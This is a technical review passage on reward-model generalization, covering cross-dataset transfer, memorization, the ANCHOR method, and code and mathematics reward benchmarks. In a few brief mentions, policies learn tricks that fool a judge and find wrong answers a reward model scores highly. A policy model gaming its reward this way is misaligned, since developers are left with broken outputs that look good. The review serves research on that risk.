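A few examples from the target can help more than a new method. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of the 650 training pairs with pairs from the target, accuracy changed greatly for many shifts, including the one from general instructions to prompts that invite flattery. The length rule was harder to remove, and persisted even when 10% of the training pairs contradicted it.

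### Finding disagreements automatically

The probing changes can reveal only wrong rules that a researcher has already thought of. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most and ask a judge which model is right. The prompts need no labels in advance, so the search can cover a large and varied collection of them.

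They took prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrote them to make them more varied and complex, and to reduce the chance that the reward models had seen them in training. For each of 1,000 prompts, they collected responses from five language models, drawn from a pool of 20. Ten reward models scored every response. Because reward models use different scales, Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest in the dataset became 0 and its highest became 1. For reward models A and B and responses 1 and 2, the discrepancy is the difference between the two margins:

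discrepancy = |[A(1) − A(2)] − [B(1) − B(2)]|.

One prompt is about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored a shorter answer 0.907 and a more detailed one 0.319, a margin of 0.588. ArmoRM, another reward model, scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a margin of −0.149. The discrepancy between the two margins is 0.737.

For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, Luo and colleagues kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged these 450 cases. If it agreed with only one of the two reward models, that model won. They ranked the reward models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these wins. The ranking changed little across five runs with newly sampled prompts and responses, whereas randomly chosen pairs gave much less stable rankings.

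Malik and colleagues had tested seven of the ten reward models on *RewardBench 2*, with very different results.

| Reward model | Rank of ten in the competition | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 average | Precise instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 | 40.3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 | 37.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 | 45.0 |
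| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 | 42.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 | 50.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 | 45.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 | 66.3 |

The best model on *RewardBench 2* came last in the competition. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well it handles unfamiliar cases. The judge agreed with the model 24.9% of the time, but the procedure selects cases where two reward models choose opposite responses. The judge must side against one of them each time, so the average agreement across the ten models is about 50%, however good they all are. A rate of 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong.

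The selection can also count a near tie as a full loss. On a question about the light that hot metals emit, ArmoRM favoured one response by 0.673, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B favoured the other by only 0.097. Nearly all of the discrepancy came from ArmoRM's strong preference, but the case still counted as a full loss for the Skywork model.

Different criteria may explain more of the reordering. *RewardBench 2* mostly tests for identifiable faults, whereas Luo and colleagues asked their judge to weigh seven qualities, including accuracy, conciseness and depth. They describe five cases in detail and never fault the losing response for a factual error. In several of these cases, a newer Skywork model lost because it preferred a response that the judge found less thorough. This could be a failure to recognise quality or a legitimate preference for a simpler answer.

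The result doesn't depend much on the choice of Claude as judge. On 200 of the selected pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other language models agreed with them almost as often. But the three researchers all work in language processing and may share tastes that other users don't.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the disputed pairs are useful for training. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of them raised its *RewardBench 2* average from 56.8 to 59.9 but lowered its score for staying on the question from 64.2 to 58.8. A comparison with 4,500 randomly selected pairs would show whether disputed pairs help more than any other extra data.

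The last column of the table is more informative than the competition on the question behind GENIES, which is whether reward models judge if a response follows the instruction. It covers explicit constraints, similar to the ban on capitals, with a random baseline of 25%. The two winners of the competition have the lowest scores of the seven models, and the three V2 models near the bottom of the competition have the highest. The reward model that agreed with the judge in 92% of disputes picked the response that obeyed an explicit constraint only 40% of the time. The V2 models belong to one family, so this pattern is not evidence of a general trade-off.

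## From one preference dataset to another

GENIES tested deliberately large changes. More often, a developer makes what looks like a much smaller change, training a reward model on one dataset of helpful answers and then using it on answers that someone else collected for the same purpose. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops in such cases, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on all three in its group.

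The table shows the pairwise accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B reward models that learned from each dataset's original labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
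|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 79.3% on its own test set to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, losing more than 60% of its advantage over guessing. Anthropic Helpful is a harder test, since even the model trained on it reached only 72.6%. Of the 18.4 points lost, 6.7 therefore reflect the harder test and 11.7 reflect training on a different dataset.

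Comparing models on the same test set is therefore fairer. In that comparison, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across all 24 transfers, half with Llama and half with Qwen3 8B. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness.

The harmlessness figure is low partly because, on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, both models trained on other datasets beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, by up to 7 points. The PKU-SafeRLHF training labels may be the cause. When Le and colleagues replaced them with labels that language models produced from written principles, accuracy on that test set rose to 93.9%. These datasets also mix many kinds of harm, so we can't tell from them whether a preference learned on one harmful topic spreads to others.

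### What differs between the datasets

Le and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts, the responses and the standard of judgment all change at once from one dataset to another. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3. People chose the better response in Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

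Of the three datasets, the two with human judges transfer worst to each other, with losses of about 12 points in each direction for Llama and 13 to 14 for Qwen. This suggests that the kind of judge is not what matters most, although the human judges also worked differently. Anthropic's chose one of two responses, while several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair. These two datasets also differ most in response length, which fits the earlier finding that unfamiliar responses do more harm than unfamiliar prompts, but three datasets are too few to separate the causes.

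An older experiment, in *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024), held more constant. It used SHP, which records Reddit users' collective preferences between answers in 18 communities. The researchers trained one Llama-7B reward model per community, tested each on all 18, and tabulated the accuracy losses. The website and the type of label stayed the same, so mainly the topic and the community's taste changed.

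Accuracy still fell sharply in some directions. Reward models trained on a group of communities that included explainlikeimfive, anthropology and changemyview did much worse on a group that included legaladvice, baking and vet. These drops are larger than typical because Zhang and colleagues chose the groups to produce large drops, as a hard test for methods that train a model on one domain after another. Their table also subtracts accuracy on the new community from accuracy on the old one, so low accuracy on a community whose votes are hard to predict looks like a failure of transfer.

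Such losses don't always carry over to a policy. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model on six communities, used its scores to label pairs from six others, and continued training the policy on those labels. On the new communities, the policy scored 0.912 out of 1, compared with 0.901 when it learned from Reddit users' own preferences. These policy scores came from another preference model, which was trained on all 18 communities and may share some of the labeling model's mistakes.

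### What reward models memorize

A reward model can do well on its own test set by learning facts about how the dataset was built. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such facts in two datasets of human choices: PRISM, in which users compared answers from 21 chatbots, and Community Alignment, in which all the answers came from one chatbot.

They trained a reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B 25 times for each dataset, leaving each user's pairs out of five of the runs. For every pair, they then calculated

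memorization = P(trained on the pair) − P(pair left out),

where each P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the response the person chose. Suppose it is 90% for models that trained on the pair and 40% for the others. Memorization is then 50 points, and nothing the models learned from other people's choices would have led them to the right answer. If both figures are 90%, the models didn't need to see the pair.

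To find out which pairs need memorizing, Verhoeven and colleagues described the responses by dozens of features, such as length, politeness and flattery. They trained a small network to predict memorization from how the two responses in a pair differed on these features, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

On pairs they had not seen, the reward models tended to score longer and more complex responses higher, and they had to memorize the exceptions. The most memorized pairs in PRISM were typically ones where the person chose a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also tended to score answers that comply with a request higher on unseen pairs, and had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal.

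Length alone doesn't explain the drop from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The preferred response is longer in 56% of HelpSteer3 pairs and 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, so always choosing the longer response would be about equally accurate on both.

The strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM was which chatbots had written the two responses. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, but they could apparently distinguish the chatbots by style, and they gave higher scores to the ones people usually liked. When a less popular chatbot had written the better answer, the models did much worse on the pair unless they had trained on it. This shortcut works on a test set with the same 21 chatbots, but it may be useless or misleading on answers from other chatbots.

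In the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or in the topics they discussed. But nearly all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to include more people with less education. The models seem to have memorized something about this wave's prompts and preferences, though it is unclear what.

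Much of what the reward models memorized also came from easy pairs, where the person strongly preferred one response. The training loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the margin grows, even when the model already ranks the responses correctly. Raising a correct margin from 1 to 3, for example, lowers the loss on a pair from 0.31 to 0.05. The loss used for PRISM also accounted for how strongly each user preferred the response, but the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength.

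These results make the drops in performance between datasets less surprising, but Verhoeven and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset, so the link is an inference. The features they studied are associated with memorization but may not cause it. The estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, although a smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model produced a similar pattern.

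### Keeping the model close to where it started

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features of the pretrained model with features that are useful only for that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes this drift. Some methods train on examples from the new dataset, but ANCHOR uses none. For a pair of responses A and B, the loss is

loss = preference loss + λ · [drift(A) + drift(B)],

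drift = average over the response's tokens of ‖h − h₀‖² / d.

Here h is the model's last-layer internal state at a token, h₀ is the state of a frozen copy of the pretrained model at the same token, and d is the number of values in a state. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers discard the frozen copy after training, so scoring a response takes no extra computation.

They tested ANCHOR in a weak-to-strong setting, which imitates people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A small "teacher" reward model trains on half of a dataset with the original labels. It then estimates which response in each pair of the other half is better, and a larger "student" trains on these estimates. The table shows the results for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights when all the training data came from HelpSteer3.

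| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student trained with ANCHOR did as well as the large model trained on original labels. When these reward models had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, ANCHOR also raised the student's success rate from 45.2% to 48.9%.

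This is one of ANCHOR's best cases. Le and colleagues report that it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other weak-to-strong methods. Of these comparisons, 48 involve new datasets, but they cover only 24 transfers because each is scored in two ways. One score is the student's gain over its teacher, and the other subtracts any loss on the source dataset. ANCHOR never fell below the teacher on the source dataset, so its two scores are always identical. It came closest to a model trained on the target dataset in 11 of the 24 transfers.

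ANCHOR also addresses a different problem from the one in the first tables, the extra loss caused by a teacher's imperfect labels. Compared with large models trained on the target dataset, students were 6.4 points worse on average with ordinary training and 5.5 points worse with ANCHOR, while large models trained on the source dataset's original labels were 5.2 points worse. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the extra loss from the teacher's labels, but the loss from changing datasets remained. Applying ANCHOR to models trained on original labels would show whether it can reduce that loss too.

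In one transfer, the student trained with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its Qwen teacher, which was trained on HelpSteer3. The larger Qwen model trained on original labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4%, so better labels would not have raised the student above its teacher.

ANCHOR worked best with λ at 0.0001, the weakest penalty that Le and colleagues tried. Stronger penalties kept the internal states closer to the pretrained model but lowered accuracy on both the source and the new datasets, so the model needs to change a good deal. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the internal states produced a larger gain on UltraFeedback but only about half the gain on Anthropic Helpful.

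Some of the published results look far more dramatic than these. Research on weak-to-strong training often reports the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with original labels − teacher).

For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, ANCHOR recovered over 2,700% of the gap between the teacher and the large model trained on original labels. The percentage is so high because the teacher scored 87.97% and the large model 88.05%, a gap of only 0.08 points, which is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The student scored 90.18%, an ordinary gain of 2.21 points over the teacher. If the large model had scored 0.2 points lower, the same student's result would have been about −1,800%. The elicitation measure in GENIES is more stable because it divides by an accuracy, which is never close to zero in practice.

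### When the request states the standard

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 cannot infer what Anthropic's annotators valued, because the prompts don't include that information. A change in criterion should be easier to handle when the prompt includes the new criterion. *RMGAP*, the benchmark in which Zhou and Li match four responses to four prompts, tests this case.

To make the responses differ, Zhou and Li defined five dimensions of style: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each has five levels, and any two of the four responses had to differ by at least eight levels in total. For example, a terse, highly formal answer and a verbose, casual one differ by four levels on each of two dimensions, which is enough. Seven language models wrote the responses, and Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt. They also checked that the solutions to mathematics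 and coding problems were correct, so that a reward model could not choose between them by finding an error.

The highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model. Its results varied by domain.

| Domain | Pairwise accuracy | Picked the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |

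The safety prompts only sound dangerous, so this domain also tests style rather than when to refuse. Zhou and Li suggest that reasoning was hardest because derivations and code leave less room for style, which makes the four responses more alike. Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark, since language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality checks. The researchers inspected 20% of the sets by hand.

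Zhou and Li prompted Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, to rank all four responses at once. It picked the best one 49.27% of the time, slightly more often than the Skywork model (49.16%). But it was far more sensitive to wording, giving the same ranking for all three versions of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

A reward model that ignores the prompt can also rank responses consistently, so high consistency is not always a good sign. Two implicit reward models gave the same ranking 56% and 59% of the time, about as often as the Skywork model, but got only about 55% of the pairwise comparisons right. Their rankings may have been consistent partly because the requested style had little effect on them.

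## Chat reward models judging code and mathematics

In *RMGAP*, all the mathematics and coding solutions were correct, and a reward model only had to find the one whose style fitted the request. More often, a developer wants to know which solution is correct, and one character can make a solution wrong. The line `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):` has an extra closing parenthesis, so Python can't run a program that contains it. A wrong sign can also invalidate a proof. Reward models trained on conversations often rely on length and style, which don't help when the correct and wrong answers look alike.

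For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each mathematics and coding problem several times, and kept one correct and one wrong answer. GPT-4o then rewrote both to give each a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per problem.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score of nearly 40 reward models, was right in 60.6% of the mathematics comparisons and 54.5% of the code comparisons. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, it was right only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code. A bias toward elaborate answers could produce such low scores without any bias toward errors. A model that couldn't detect the error and always rated the more elaborate answer higher would score 0% on these comparisons,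 and 100% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. On safety questions, where a refusal looks very different from a harmful answer, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.7%.

### Correctness, speed and security of code

Newer general reward models find many more bugs. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested 45 existing reward models and six of their own on about 8,900 pairs of programs, where one program in each pair is better on one of five criteria. More than half the pairs test correctness, typically with a faulty program and its repaired version. Many of the others come from GitHub and show a file before and after a change that the project accepted. Several language models had to agree that the change had a single purpose, and a language model then wrote a request to go with the code.

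| Reward model | Type | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | General | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | General | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | Mathematics | 84.8% | 61.7% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 56.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 77.4% | 59.3% | 55.6% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
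| CodeScaler-8B | Code | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Themis-RM-8B | Code | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

The general Skywork model judged code correctness as well as CodeScaler, a code specialist of the same size. But most existing models did worse on bugs from GitHub than on bugs from programming contests, so the high averages partly reflect familiar problem types. Generative reward models that rate one program at a time were much weaker. R3-Qwen3-14B scored 56.8% on correctness, which Paul and colleagues attribute to ratings too coarse to separate similar programs.

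They call existing reward models "largely unusable" for criteria other than correctness. This description fits the mathematics models and judgments of speed, but it is too harsh for the best general models, which were right on about three quarters of the security and readability pairs.

The base model can learn to judge speed despite the weak results, but training on correctness didn't teach it to. When Paul and colleagues trained their 8-billion-weight model only on correctness pairs, it reached 90.3% on correctness but 58.8% on speed. The same base model reached 82.7% on speed when trained only on speed pairs. Some of this improvement may come from regularities in how the datasets pair programs, since Paul and colleagues built much of their training data with the same GitHub procedure as the test. They used different repositories and earlier changes for the training data, but the similarity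 probably also helps explain the Themis models' lead.

Most Themis training examples include an instruction that names the criterion. Leaving out these instructions lowered average accuracy only from 89.8% to 87.9%. The test may understate the instructions' value because it excludes code changes with several purposes, so a model rarely has to make choices such as between a faster program and a more readable one.

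Paul and colleagues found that mathematics reward models help with code only when the question is whether an algorithm is correct. AceMath-72B-RM fits this finding, but the benefit may come from its size and base model. AceMath-7B-RM scored almost ten points lower on correctness than the Skywork model of similar size. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general model, scored 79.3%, while a version with extra mathematics training scored 77.8% and one with extra code training scored 79.8%. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes two experiments in which accuracy fell when a mathematics process reward model guided a language model writing Python.

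### Unfamiliar programming languages

Paul and colleagues measured transfer between programming languages by training their 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs from either all eight languages in the test or only one.

| Training pairs | C | C++ | C# | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 84.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 88.0% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
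| Python only | 72.1% | 69.8% | 69.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Java only | 80.3% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

Python training carried over almost fully to JavaScript, but accuracy on C, C++, C#, Go and Java was 12 to 15 points lower than after training on all languages. Paul and colleagues attribute this to typing. Python and JavaScript check whether a value is, for example, a number or text only while the program runs, whereas the other five languages check beforehand. Their claim that Java training transfers better to languages that check beforehand is true only in comparison with Python training. Compared with training on all languages, Java training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on JavaScript but by 4 points or more on C, C++, C# and Go.

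The base model was presumably trained on code in all these languages before any preference training, so this is an easier test than a new language would be. The breadth of the preference training also matters. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained on the 26 million general preference pairs from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), scored 77.5% on C++ and 79.8% on C#. It beat the model trained only on Python pairs by 8 to 10 points, although both use a Qwen3 base model of the same size.

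### Many candidates and deliberate tricks

A reward model that judges pairs accurately may still fail to pick a working program from a long list. Paul and colleagues collected 40 solutions per contest problem, ran them against tests, and measured how well reward models ranked fully correct solutions in their top ten. The Skywork model scored 90 to 91%, depending on the programming language. Athene-RM-70B scored 25 to 29%, although it was slightly more accurate than Skywork at judging correctness in pairs.

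General models also did badly when the pairs contained tricks meant to fool a judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right on 57 to 58% of these pairs and Athene-RM-70B on 52 to 54%, compared with 72 to 75% for Themis-RM-8B. A policy could learn similar tricks during training if they raise its reward.

### Mathematics with better-matched wrong answers

The best reward models score above 95% on the mathematics pairs in the original *RewardBench*. But people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, so a model can often find the correct solution by choosing the shorter one, without checking the mathematics. RewardMATH removes this clue by having GPT-4 rewrite the correct solution, and adds nine wrong solutions written by language models. According to *AceMath* (2024), most reward models picked the correct solution about 30% of the time or less.

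Much of that drop comes from the number of wrong solutions. If a reward model scored the correct solution higher in 87.5% of pairwise comparisons, and the comparisons were independent, it would score the correct solution above all nine wrong ones 30% of the time. That is three times the rate expected from guessing. The comparisons aren't independent, because all nine involve the same correct solution, so the real pairwise accuracy may be lower than 87.5%.

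More recent results are better. Malik and colleagues report that the best scalar reward model on the mathematics questions in *RewardBench 2* was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 77.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model they used as a judge, scored 89.8%. They checked every mathematics item by hand because programs that extract final answers make mistakes.

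*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, both taken from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at the same difficult question. In 2024, five leading reward models picked the correct answer in 64 to 84% of the 56 mathematics pairs. On the 42 coding pairs, four of them scored exactly 50% and the fifth scored 55%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B later reached 89.3% on mathematics and 78.6% on coding, though the coding figure has a margin of error of about 12 points because there are so few pairs.

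Tan and colleagues also asked four language models to solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems but judged only 60% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. The other three models showed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in mathematics are easier to identify than errors in code. Judges may also do better in mathematics because they can solve the problem and see which answer matches their own. This is harder with code, since two correct programs may have little text in common.

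A model's mathematical ability seems to limit how well it can judge mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between eight open language models' scores on a mathematics test and their accuracy as judges on RewardMATH. All eight come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so they are not independent examples.

A strong base model may need little mathematics or code in its preference training. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, trained separate generative reward models on mathematics, code and safety, and tested them on *RewardBench*.

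| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Safety training improved judgments of code as much as code training did. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning how to compare two answers and reach a verdict. Training on mathematics or code, however, made judgments of safety worse. The mathematics scores also partly reflect the shortcut of choosing the concise solution.

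Reward models can also judge the quality of the written reasoning instead of checking the answer. Xu and colleagues found that deleting the problem statement hardly affected the models' choices, while replacing it with the statement of another problem did the most damage, especially on harder problems. This suggests that the models detect when a solution doesn't match the question. That helps them reject an answer to a different problem, but an incorrect solution to the given problem may still match the question.

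### Running the program or checking the answer

Developers can often avoid these difficulties by running a program against tests. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much a learned judge can miss. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two further-trained versions of it wrote programs for 421 problems. Of the programs from the two trained versions, 63 to 67% were not valid Python, mostly because of a wrong closing bracket. The cause of these errors is unknown. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged the programs by reading them alongside a reference solution, approved 61% of the invalid programs from one version, although no invalid program from any version passed the tests.

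The damage almost disappeared from the judge's scores when one approved answer in 128 attempts counted as success.

| Model | Valid programs | Success according to the judge | Success according to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 33.1% | 96.4% | 28.3% |

The gap between the judge and the tests exaggerates the judge's errors, because the tests also failed good programs. Many tests expected a function name that the problem didn't mention. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's success rate on the affected set of problems rose from 12% to 79%. The judge is also an older model, and a stronger one might notice more of the bracket errors. But Python's syntax check finds these errors without a judge or tests, and without running the program.

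Tests can assess less code, and fewer of its qualities, than a reward model can. Paul and colleagues point out that tests require a program that runs on its own, while most real code depends on other files or libraries. Language models can write missing tests, but those tests may be wrong. Measured running times vary with what else the computer is doing, and no test measures whether another programmer could understand the code.

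Automatically checking the final answer to a mathematics problem requires a known answer to compare it with, and a proof has none. The check can also reject a correct answer because of its format. Tan and colleagues found such cases when building JudgeBench, and removed answers on which the automatic check and a language model disagreed.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing the reward for code on execution wherever possible. Learned preferences can then reward secondary qualities, preferably only after a program has passed its tests. Otherwise a polished but broken program could score higher than a plain one that works. For unfinished code that can't run, the paper suggests a comparison with reference code or a reward model trained on such comparisons. Learned judges are also useful for security, where reliable tests are often unavailable.

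### Training on a chat reward model's scores

A policy can improve at mathematics and code even when its reward model judges both imperfectly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

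| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 44.1% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 79.4% |

MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, HumanEval and MBPP test writing short Python programs, and Arena-Hard compares open-ended answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Chat training with the reward model scored far higher on Arena-Hard than mathematics training with an answer check, nearly as high on MATH500 and HumanEval, and lower on AIME and MBPP. The 2.6-point gap on AIME may be partly chance, since two runs of another configuration differed by 1.5 points.

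Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model captures some aspects of correctness, and results on JudgeBench and *RewardBench 2* indicate that this one does. Training also averages over about 61,000 scored responses, so occasional misjudgments can cancel out if they don't all favour the same kind of error. But when a developer uses a reward model to pick one program out of 40, a single misjudgment can decide the result.

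Yin and colleagues also ran the chat training with two smaller reward models from the same family. Comparing the resulting policies can show whether reward models that scored higher on the earlier tests also produced better policies.

| Reward model | JudgeBench coding | RewardBench 2 mathematics | Policy on HumanEval | Policy on MBPP | Policy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 59.5% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 78.6% |
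| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 66.7% | 73.2% | 81.7% | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 56.4% | 79.2% |

The reward model that was best at judging code produced the best policy on HumanEval but the worst on MBPP, and the three policies scored almost the same on MATH500. Three runs are weak evidence, but they fit Malik and colleagues' warning that choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy.

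Much of the improvement may not depend on judging code or mathematics. Training on the mathematics prompts raised HumanEval by 24 points, even though the prompts contained almost no programming and the answer check never scored a program. Chat training on only 1,000 prompts brought HumanEval to 83.5% and MATH500 to 76.4%. The base model apparently had these abilities already but used them unreliably, and several kinds of training made it more reliable. The improvement in mathematics was not only in answer formatting, since chat training also reduced reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% to 20.0% of problems.

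The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Chat training raised its score from 43.6% to 47.2% on MATH500 and from 54.9% to 56.7% on HumanEval, and barely changed its score on MBPP. Fetanat cites research in which models appeared to improve even when the rewards carried no information about the task. Repeating the Qwen experiment with random rewards would show how much of Qwen's gain depends on the reward model's judgment.

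The main runs each lasted only 60 rounds of training, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. In much longer runs, the policy would have more chances to find wrong answers that the reward model scores highly, so the weak results on deliberately misleading code would matter more.

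## Mathematics reward models on harder problems and other subjects

Chat reward models misjudge many mathematics solutions, so developers also train reward models for mathematics. The training problems are mostly school and competition problems with known answers. Developers want to use these models on problems that people can't label reliably, and on subjects such as law and medicine, where expert labels are expensive.

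### Scoring the answer or the steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Developers sample many solutions, compare their final answers with the known answer, and train the model to predict which solutions are correct. A process reward model scores every step, so its training data needs a label for each step. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people labeled the steps. Math-Shepherd, a cheaper method, has a language model continue from a step several times and counts the step as good if the continuations often reach the right answer.

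Both kinds usually learn from labels that mark single solutions as right or wrong, rather than from preference pairs. Their scores are estimated probabilities between 0 and 1, so they don't have the arbitrary additive constant of Bradley–Terry scores.

To rank solutions, developers combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.3, the product is 0.22, the average is 0.75 and the last score is 0.9. The low third score sharply reduces the minimum and the product, but it lowers the average less and doesn't affect the last score. The product also falls as solutions get longer, so ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.60.

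Developers can then use best-of-N or weighted majority voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that travels 1 kilometer in 2.5 hours and crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, where the question is how long the hallway is. Ordinary majority voting chose 36 meters, which got 139 votes but comes from treating hours and seconds as the same unit. The right answer, 10 meters, got 99 votes. Weighted voting chose 10 because the scores of the right solutions added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for the wrong ones.

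### Training on easier problems

The robot problem belongs to the hardest of five levels in MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained policies and reward models on solutions to easy problems only, then tested them on 500 problems from all levels. They built both on Llemma, an open language model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion weights.

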